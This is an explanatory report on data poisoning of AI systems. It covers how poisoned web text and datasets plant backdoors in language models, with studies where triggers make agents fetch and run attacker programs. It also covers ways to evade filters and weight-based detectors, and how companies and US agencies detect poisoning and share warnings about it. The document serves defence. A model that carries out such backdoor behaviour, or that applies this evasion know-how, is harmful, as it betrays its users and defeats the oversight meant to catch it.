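# How governments and companies share information to detect and respond to data poisoning of AI systems

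## What data poisoning is and why no single organisation sees all of it

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an AI system learns from or looks up, to change how the system behaves. An attacker can do this without breaking into a network, for example by leaving text on a public web page or adding records to a shared dataset and waiting for a developer to collect them. By the time the system misbehaves, the data has usually passed through several organisations, each holding a different piece of the evidence. Companies and governments have long shared warnings about malicious software, and have begun to extend those arrangements to AI.

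### How poison gets in

A language model uses a huge set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Training gradually adjusts the parameters so that the predictions fit the training text better. The parameters therefore come to reflect whatever patterns the text contains, including any that someone planted. If nonsense reliably follows an odd phrase in the training text, the model predicts that text better by producing nonsense after the phrase.

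Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task. Many developers also have people rate the model's answers, then train it further to favour the answers they liked. After release, a system may also use retrieval, which fetches documents when somebody asks a question and places them alongside the question. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats each of these stages as a point where an attacker could introduce poisoned data.

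The web is the widest entry point for poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that a stranger leaves in a comment section would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all of several large open training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the existing comments with planted text, using stored copies of the pages to avoid harming real sites. About 72% of the planted text survived conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained got past the filters that developers use to remove junk. Together, these rates imply that planted text from about 0.13% of pages would reach a training set, roughly twice the share that all of Wikipedia takes up in the open corpus they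 used for comparison. The estimate is based on one set of filters and may be too high, since some sites have defences against automated posting that stored pages don't show.

Some people are already trying to poison AI systems. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers an endless supply of faulty computer code. Its organisers say openly that they want to damage AI systems. Landymore reported no harm to any model and thought companies might filter the material out.

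Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If a page has changed since the list was compiled, users may download content the compiler never saw. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could exploit this to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, for about $60.

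Fine-tuning sets are smaller and narrower, which in Hershkovitz's view makes them easier to influence. Poisoning through user feedback has the longest public record. In 2016, users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot rapidly changed how it talked by talking to it. Poisoning retrieval takes the least data. The same survey cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. This kind of poisoning is also simpler to repair, because the model itself is clean and the documents can be deleted.

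### What the poison does

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a reference taxonomy of attacks on AI called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. For poisoning, a simpler division by effect is more useful. Some attacks make a model worse at everything, some slant its answers on a chosen subject, and some plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present.

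General damage depends on the share of the data that is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one with a fraction ε of its text corrupted. They compared the two by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is by a model's own predictions; a model with higher perplexity on ordinary text is a worse model. The relative increase Δ followed an approximate power law:

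Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^a

The exponent a was, unexpectedly, not a whole number. They proved that if the training objective varied smoothly with the share of poison, ε, around a well-behaved optimum, a would generally be 2, and cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. They explain exponents below 2 by the rare, extreme examples in natural data. With these lower exponents, small doses do relatively more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Even so, they had to use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and a developer who compares the model with a clean one will notice the loss of quality.

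Slanted answers are harder to spot. Graf and colleagues also trained models on small amounts of text praising one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. With such text at 0.1% of the training data, a model of 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted name in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect, bringing the rates to 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one, but in the smallest model about 40% of the slant remained. The real-world worry is propaganda. Hershkovitz points to the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it for training.

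General quality tests are little help in detecting a backdoor, because the model performs normally until someone supplies the trigger, and testers do not know what the trigger is.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. It was published in October 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and two British bodies, the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into it. They also varied the amount of clean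 text for the smaller models and ran every set-up three times, producing 72 models trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens.

The backdoor was simple and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output, where a rise of 50 means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

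The percentage of poisoned data hardly mattered, as the 250 documents worked on both the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, commonly 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical quantity of text. Souly and colleagues also used fine-tuning to give an 8-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

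The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant, and in a side experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one. Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to plant. Anthropic notes in its account of the work that earlier research had found it harder to plant faulty code or to get round safety training, and it leaves open whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters. The researchers also put the poison into the data themselves, whereas a real attacker first needs control of some data that a developer will include in a training set. Anthropic regards getting that access, rather than the exact number of documents, as the main limit on attackers.

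### What later experiments changed

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives later training. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned only that stage. They then gave each model a full course of clean training, which turned it into an agent that works by running commands on a computer. This backdoor was much more harmful than one that produces gibberish, because the trigger would make the agent fetch and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

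The backdoor survived, and the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The figure for the smallest model was 13.1%, so greater size made the attack more effective. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

But 0.1% of that corpus is about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the rate fell to 1.4%, compared with 20% for the same trigger with the full half million. This was a single run, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably made much larger models produce gibberish. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour,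 so a developer cannot use it as a general threshold for danger or safety.

Results also differ on whether later training removes poisoning. It mostly removed the slant that Graf and colleagues planted, especially in larger models, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived and was stronger in larger models. The two teams used different poison and different training methods, and all their models were small by current standards. Developers have no good grounds for relying on fine-tuning to remove a problem their model has inherited.

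Poisoned data can have no visible effect until clean data is added to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists written for other users without that instruction, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone doesn't tie the German to the name. The clean lists provide a contrast by showing the same task with other names and without the German instruction.

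The effect appeared only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones and the number of poisoned examples reached a minimum, and unrelated training data weakened it. Even so, it means that an organisation can train a test model on a suspect batch of data, find nothing wrong, and pass on data that creates a backdoor in another organisation's model.

### Who holds which piece

Hershkovitz describes poisoning attacks on deployed language models as still "largely theoretical", so a hypothetical incident is used here to show how the evidence would be split among organisations. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, and fine-tunes it on a public dataset of 2,000,000 records. Of these, 250 (one in 8,000) are poisoned, all from a single web domain. The company sells the product to hospitals and a federal agency. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning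 runs used at most 100,000 clean examples, so the company cannot tell from the number of poisoned records alone whether its model has a backdoor.

At least five parties hold evidence about this incident. Graf and colleagues divide control over web data in a similar way. Site owners control whether strangers can post, crawler operators control what the archive captures, and developers control what the filters keep. The following breakdown roughly extends their division to the whole incident.

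| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site owner | Who posted or changed the text, when, and from which account or address | Which datasets copied the page |
| Dataset host | Uploads, earlier versions, and often who downloaded the data | What each user mixed it with, and how the resulting models behave |
| Developer | Its own training data, the model's parameters, its test results | Who wrote the bad records; what the original model learned from; often, what customers type |
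| Customer | Real questions and answers, and any harm that followed | Anything about the training data |
| Intelligence agency | Possibly who is behind the web domain, and what else they have attacked | The company's data and models, unless the company hands them over |

The last row is the most speculative because agencies do not publish what they know about particular attackers, though they do give general advice. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has issued joint guidance on AI data security with the FBI, CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and foreign partners. The guidance lists maliciously modified data among the main risks.

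Each of these parties can easily reach the wrong conclusion on its own. A hospital that gets one bizarre answer will probably blame the ordinary unreliability of language models. The dataset host sees 250 unremarkable records among two million. The site owner may see a burst of odd posts, call it spam and delete it, along with the best evidence of who did it. An agency might have had the domain on a list for months without knowing that anyone had trained a model on it.

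The hospital, the company and the dataset's host can learn more about the attack by sharing a few facts. If the hospital passes on the exact question that triggered the bizarre answer, the company can look for similar wording in its training data. If that search leads to one web domain, the company has an indicator, a sign of the attack that others can check for. The host can then search the dataset for that domain and warn everyone else who downloaded the data, including developers whose customers have noticed nothing yet. The company doesn't have to share its model, and the hospital doesn't have to share patient records.

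Anthropic has argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. This holds for a defender who has both. The company here has its fine-tuning data and its model, but it has never seen the text on which somebody else pre-trained the original model, and a backdoor could just as well have come from that text. The dataset host has the data but none of the models. Much of the defender's advantage therefore exists only if the parties share information.

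### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is an attempt to distinguish several kinds of communication that people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs an information-sharing agreement among them that covers data poisoning.

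The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. It is generally voluntary, runs in every direction, and happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. It depends heavily on trust, because companies will stop sharing candidly if they expect to be fined or sued for it. Incident reporting starts with a particular event that meets a set definition. The report goes one way, from the company to an authority, usually because a law, regulation or agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage, fixing the cause and recovering. The affected developer normally leads it, with outside help in serious cases.

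In the invented incident, the company shares information when it tells the dataset host that one domain looks suspicious, before it is sure. If it later establishes that the model gave dangerous answers in a hospital, and a law requires it to notify a regulator, that notice is an incident report. Withdrawing the model and preparing a clean one is incident response. All three involve the same 250 records, but their deadlines, recipients and legal consequences differ.

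Confusing voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting causes practical problems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if joining a sharing group can itself trigger a duty to report. It also warns that broad duties produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that receiving reports does not give a body the ability to act on them. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an obvious interest in narrow duties, and a regulator might well draw the line elsewhere. Its reasoning about early suspicions is convincing, though. One strange answer from one hospital is unlikely to meet any legal definition of an incident, but it may be the first sign of an attack that anyone gets, so voluntary sharing is the suitable way to pass it on.

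## Detecting a suspected attack and deciding whether it is real

In the invented incident, a hospital has sent the company a question that produced a bizarre answer, and the company wants to know whether poisoned data caused it. In roughly increasing order of cost, the company can check where its data came from, screen the records for oddities, test the model, and retrain without the records it suspects. It may need several of these checks, because each misses attacks that another might catch.

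### Provenance records and file hashes

The easiest check is to see whether the data has changed since its publisher released it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different code. If the publisher released a hash for each record, the company can recompute the hashes and compare them with the published ones to find every record that has changed.

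The NSA wrote the May 2025 guidance *AI Data Security* with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain, and much of it is about keeping records like these. The agencies ask curators to attach a hash to all raw data and to download the data again periodically to check for changes. Users should check the hashes when they download the data and discard whatever fails. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision digitally, and a ledger that people can add to but not edit should hold the history. Before a training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. The agencies also want buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data.

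CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt these practices. The company's federal customer is therefore part of the intended audience and could ask the company for such a certificate.

Hashes are good at exposing pages that an attacker changed after a dataset listed them, for example by buying an expired domain. According to the guidance, controlling enough of a dataset this way to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many cases. Hashes do not detect frontrunning, in which the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, because the poisoned page becomes part of the official copy and its hash is correct. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, and the guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

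A failed hash check is also weak evidence of an attack, since web pages change for many innocent reasons. A general web crawl has no original version to compare against. For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting only material that appears on many sites. That rule would have excluded all 250 poisoned records here, because they came from one domain, but it would also exclude anything that only one site publishes.

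### Screening the records

Screening software flags records that look unusual, such as near-duplicates, odd character strings or text with very high perplexity. The agencies recommend screening before every training or fine-tuning run, though they call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

When poisoned records are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of what even an excellent filter flags. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones would catch nearly all the poison in the full dataset, but it would also flag about 2,000 of the almost two million clean records. These rates, like the incident itself, are hypothetical.

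Now suppose a partner tells the company that one domain looks suspicious. The company finds from its provenance data that 5,000 of its records came from that domain, so it runs the same filter on only those records.

| | Whole dataset | Suspect domain only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records searched | 2,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Poisoned records among them | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned records flagged | about 248 | about 248 |
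| Clean records flagged | about 2,000 | about 5 |
| Total flagged | about 2,247 | about 252 |
| Share of flagged records that are poisoned | 11% | 98% |

The filter itself hasn't improved. It is 990 times as likely to flag a poisoned record as a clean one (99% divided by 0.1%), so a flag always multiplies the odds of poison by 990:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × 990

Across the whole dataset, the odds start at about 1 to 8,000 and end at about 1 to 8. Within the suspect domain, they start at 1 to 19 and end at about 52 to 1.

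The company might have done this without the tip. If it knows where each record came from, it can group its 2,247 flagged records by domain. A clean domain with 5,000 records should produce about five flags, but this one would produce about 252, so it would stand out.

The tip is more useful when the filter fails. An attacker can test poison against common filters and rewrite it until it passes, leaving the company with 2,000 false alarms and no pattern to find. With the tip, the company can still drop all 5,000 records from the domain. That removes the 250 poisoned records along with 4,750 clean ones, a loss of 0.24% of the dataset that few developers would miss. A tip about one domain would be much less useful if the attacker spread the poison over fifty.

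Poisoned data could realistically get past a filter. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used contained no German, and Hu and colleagues successfully used an ordinary file path as a trigger. Reading the flagged records by hand is still worthwhile, and would take about 37 hours for 2,247 records at a minute each, but a careful reader would also have approved those number lists.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues both suggest that the company shouldn't count on clean data to dilute poisoned samples. These results cast doubt on earlier advice from the NSA and its partners, who suggest adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when these are few, so that the model "forgets" them.

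### Testing the model's behaviour

The company's best lead is the hospital's question. The company can send the question to the model repeatedly, removing a few words each time, to see which words produce the bizarre answer. Without such a lead, it has to guess at triggers.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well guessing can find a backdoor's trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label dangerous messages as safe, and others made it hostile in tone or towards a named person. The simplest search tested about 24,000 vocabulary tokens and the real trigger, inserting each into roughly 150 prompts and ranking them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated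 searches, which use the model's gradients to work towards an effective input, never found the trigger. They found generic strings that break a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

This result somewhat overstates how well a defender would do, because the experimenters put the real trigger in the pool and the search requires knowing which bad behaviour to look for. The search also produces false leads. On one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the verdict, so finding one that did was not evidence of a real trigger. Hughes and colleagues separated most of the false leads from real triggers by also measuring how strongly the input interacts with the parameters that govern the behaviour. Real triggers tended to suppress that interaction.

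A trigger can also be a concept instead of a fixed phrase. A model with a backdoor trained to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of trials. Defenders can therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the exact words, but the trigger is harder to share as an indicator. A partner who searched only for the reported phrase could miss records that plant the same behaviour.

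Ordinary benchmarks may also offer a hint. Scores on most of them barely changed in these models, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% in some. The company needs a clean version of its own model to compare against to see such a shift.

### Microsoft's scanner

What if nobody knows the trigger or the behaviour? Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built at Microsoft for this case. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner works in four steps:

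1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and collects what comes out under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Some of the output is memorised training data.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, with a method that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This yields a list of candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect inside the model, keeping the ten most suspicious.
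4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x it is the average, over a set of prompts p, of

γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low total is suspicious. The first term measures attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the rest. It is low when the prompt's own words draw little on the candidate, since a backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the question. The second is low when the output becomes very predictable. The third is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable.

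The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It found 36 of the 41 whose trigger produced a fixed sentence and five of the six whose trigger produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On 12 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two rival methods.

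Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13, so the real false-alarm rate could be too high for a public library of many thousands of models. The researchers also trained nearly all the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, with two triggers. Where the scanner failed, the trigger either got lost among the leaked strings or wasn't in the final ten.

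Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner, which needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss some other types. Microsoft recommends it as one of several defences. The company in the incident has the files, so it can run the scan. But the scan's final step has ready-made tests only for fixed outputs and insecure code, so a backdoor that altered drug doses would need its own test.

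The leaked phrase doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the backdoor, and in one small model a single character was enough. The hospital's question presumably doesn't need to contain the attacker's exact phrase either.

### Other ways to look inside a model

Some triggers depend on the meaning of a prompt, which leaves the model little text to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison when they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own. They instead train a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because the training prompts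 don't contain the trigger. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look at where the internal activity differs most.

One test model quoted Voldemort when users professed devotion to Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7. A subtler backdoor, which appeared only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position, scored 7.0, against 3.7 for near misses. That difference is much less clear, and a supplier to a federal agency might worry about this sort of trigger. The method also needs test prompts that come somewhere near the trigger. The researchers added a few groups of such prompts to the test set by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

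It may even be possible to detect a backdoor without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic, computed from the parameters alone, that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. It identified none of 16 when the attacker shielded the layers that the method reads and filled them with noise. This evasion requires control of the training, which the maker of an open-weight model has and someone who can only plant web pages lacks.

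Other results suggest caution about any detection method that looks for something that doesn't belong. In models with a planted trigger for switching languages, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger used some of the same components that normally handle French and German, so a detector that searches for unusual components could miss it. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested more than 30,000 models with detectors that need no clean data and found that the detectors failed on most pre-trained models.

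Detecting an attack is much easier once someone knows the trigger. When the triggers were known, *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a model's internal features to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. A partner who shares a confirmed trigger therefore saves the recipient the hardest part of the search.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoored models, in 2019 and started work the following year. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, starting with image classifiers and reaching large language models in 2024.

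The teams settled on two main approaches. Some analysed a model's parameters for statistical oddities, which was fast but worked less well as models grew. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger, which took far more computing but was arguably more successful in the competition.

In the 2024 language-model round, four teams perfectly distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. Every trigger in those models worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly random guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, weaker backdoors had only slightly reduced most detectors' performance. A perfect score on one collection of models is poor evidence that a detector will catch a real attack, because an attacker has no reason to make the trigger work every time.

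Reese and colleagues also report that detectors easily overfitted to the models they were trained on, and that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team. The second result is a reason for companies to share detection tools as well as warnings. However, the programme focused on finished models and did little on screening datasets, so it is less useful to a company that holds its own fine-tuning data.

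They expected other programmes to continue the work. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, describes a programme that forms a red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its questions include how to defeat cameras and laser sensors, which is very different from screening text. In April, IARPA (2026) released five more AI programmes, meant to get new capabilities to the intelligence agencies faster.

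### Retraining without the suspect records

The company can test whether the suspect records caused the answer by retraining the model without them. Hughes and colleagues made this comparison in their experiments by training, for every backdoored model, a matching one on the same data minus the poison. The triggers that stood out in the backdoored models had no counterpart in the clean ones.

The company would repeat its fine-tuning from the original open-weight model, with the 5,000 records removed and everything else the same. It should also train a version with 5,000 randomly chosen records removed, in case any change to the data makes the odd answer disappear. Training involves chance, so it is worth the money to train each version a few times. The company would then ask every resulting model the hospital's question.

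If the bizarre answer disappears only when the suspect records are removed, those records very probably caused it. If it appears in every version, the cause may be in the open-weight model or in records that the company hasn't identified. The company can't retrain the open-weight model without its pre-training data, so it then needs help from the model's developer.

Training a model on the suspect records alone would take less compute, but that test would have missed Clarke and colleagues' number lists. Retraining also reveals only what investigators think to test for, so they would miss a second backdoor with a different trigger. Deciding whether the cleaned model is fit to replace the old one is a separate step that belongs to the response.

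### Attack, error or ordinary bad data

A confirmed link between some records and a bad answer doesn't show that anyone meant harm. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners say that a gradual decline in a model's performance suggests data drift, meaning that the world no longer matches the training data, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack.

The rule is a reasonable start, but it works badly for backdoors, which leave ordinary performance unchanged and so give a monitor no dramatic change to detect. It can also give the wrong answer, because one of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would cause a very abrupt change.

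Models also learn false associations without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of an image model that always associates cows with grass. Natural Trojans caused persistent false alarms in TrojAI, and attackers can exploit them much as they would a planted backdoor. Microsoft likewise warns that benign failures in building a model can produce backdoor-like behaviour. So even a very reliable trigger isn't proof that someone planted it.

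The better evidence of intent is usually in the records and their history. An accident is hard to believe if the same unusual phrase appears in records on unrelated subjects, always followed by the same kind of answer. A broken page template can repeat a phrase hundreds of times, but it is unlikely to pair the phrase with a consistent and harmful response. Suspicion should also rise if the domain changed hands shortly before the text appeared, or if all 250 records date from the same afternoon. The company can see some of this in its own data, but it has to ask the site owner and the dataset host for the rest, which means telling them some of what it suspects before it is sure.

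### How sure to be before telling others

How much confidence a warning needs depends on what the recipient will do with it. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is right, H the harm that a correct warning would prevent and C the cost of a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If there is a 10% chance that the attack is real, raising the alarm is justified only when the harm it would prevent is more than nine times the harm a false alarm would cause. A private question to the dataset host easily meets that test, because the host spends perhaps an hour looking at one domain, while a real backdoor could affect everyone who downloaded the data. The company can reasonably ask once it has reproduced the hospital's bizarre answer and found similar wording in a cluster of records, without waiting for a retrained model. It should also tell the hospitals early, so that their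 staff can check the model's answers in the meantime.

A warning to every downloader does more harm if it is wrong. Hundreds of developers may throw away good data, and the warning damages the reputation of the domain's owner, who could easily be a victim of the same attacker. Before sending one, the company should read the flagged records and show that the suspected trigger works on its model but not on the original one. If the trigger also works on the original, the poison may be upstream, and a warning about the dataset would send people to the wrong place. A retraining comparison would strengthen the case further, but it shouldn't delay the warning if patients are at risk. Naming the attacker publicly would require evidence about people and accounts that the company almost certainly doesn't have.

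A weak suspicion can also look stronger as people pass it on. If the company tells two partners about the domain and both mention it to the host, the host may believe it has three independent sightings. The company should say which checks it has run and which it hasn't, and anyone who passes the tip on should say whether they have checked the data themselves or only heard about it.

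## Which government body to tell

The company in the invented incident can drop 5,000 records and write to the dataset host on its own, but it can't easily find out whether the same domain has been used in attacks on other organisations, warn victims it doesn't know about, or learn who registered the domain. Governments can do some of this, though no single American agency does all of it. CISA is the best place to start in most poisoning cases, but other agencies are more useful in some. The company needs to know which agency suits its case, because the US government has been reorganising these bodies since early 2025 and several of the new ones have little to do with poisoned data.

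### How a report moves through CISA

CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. In 2021 it set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) to work with companies on current threats. Membership is voluntary, and members plan defences and share warnings with CISA and other agencies.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how AI developers, suppliers and users can report through the JCDC. A company that isn't a member can still report by email, and there is an encrypted web form. CISA asks members to share "early and often" because the root causes of AI security problems are hard to identify. It accepts incomplete reports and unconfirmed suspicions, so the company could write to CISA and the dataset host at about the same time.

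The playbook gives only the outline of what happens next. For a tip about one web domain, the steps would probably look like this:

1. CISA's staff triage the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should look at it. One strange answer in one hospital might rank low, but a federal customer should move it up.
2. Analysts check the claims and combine them with other reports. If another developer has already written in about the same domain, somebody can now notice.
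3. They anonymise the report by removing details that identify the sender.
4. They enrich it with information from elsewhere, such as other domains that the same person registered.
5. CISA passes the result to companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners. The sender can limit how far it travels with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share something.

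Anonymising a warning may hide the company that reported the problem less well for poisoning than for ordinary malware. Thousands of organisations can receive the same malicious email, so a warning about it reveals little about who reported it. But if only two or three companies sell hospitals a product built on a particular dataset, a warning that mentions both the dataset and hospitals could narrow the source to those few companies. The reporting company can reduce this risk by asking CISA to leave out its customers' sector, since developers don't need that detail to search their own data for a bad domain.

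In return, CISA may share ways of detecting the attack, notify other victims, or coordinate action against the attacker's infrastructure. It can also issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, one of which is the company's customer, so it could order them to check for products built on the dataset or to stop using those products. It can't order hospitals, the dataset host or the maker of the open-weight model to act, so it has to persuade them.

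The playbook gives no deadline for any step, so the company shouldn't delay its own warnings while it waits for an answer. CISA also puts risks to human life and health outside the playbook's scope and tells organisations to handle them through their own procedures. If the poisoned model recommended a dangerous drug dose, CISA would want to hear about the poisoning, but the company would have to raise the danger to patients with the hospitals and, where the law requires, a health regulator.

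### CISA's lost staff

CISA shrank from roughly 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025, after the Trump administration encouraged resignations and cut jobs. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, said the agency was working with its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, to replace lost staff.

Headcount is a crude measure of how well CISA would handle a poisoning report. CISA can run a web form just as well with a third fewer people. Losing staff is more likely to hurt analysis and enrichment, which take time and, for poisoning reports, an understanding of how training data shapes a model. People with that understanding are scarce and can earn far more at AI companies. The headcount totals don't show how many of them CISA had or how many left.

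A company should plan for a slow or limited response. CISA's remaining staff can quickly share a domain name and a list of file hashes, but they may take much longer to find out what is wrong with a model that a company sends them.

### The NSA, the FBI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The NSA set up its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023, within its office for working with private companies. The centre led the writing of *AI Data Security*, the guidance on hashes and provenance that the company may already follow. The NSA is responsible for the security of the government's most sensitive systems and also helps defence contractors, so it is the natural contact if the poisoned model has reached a military customer. It also collects foreign intelligence, so it may recognise a domain that others would not.

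Companies may get little information back when they report a domain. An intelligence agency that recognises the domain might be unable to say so without revealing how it knows. Its most useful response would then be to add the domain to a general list of malicious addresses without explanation. A company without defence work will probably get only published advice from the NSA, and can let CISA pass the report on.

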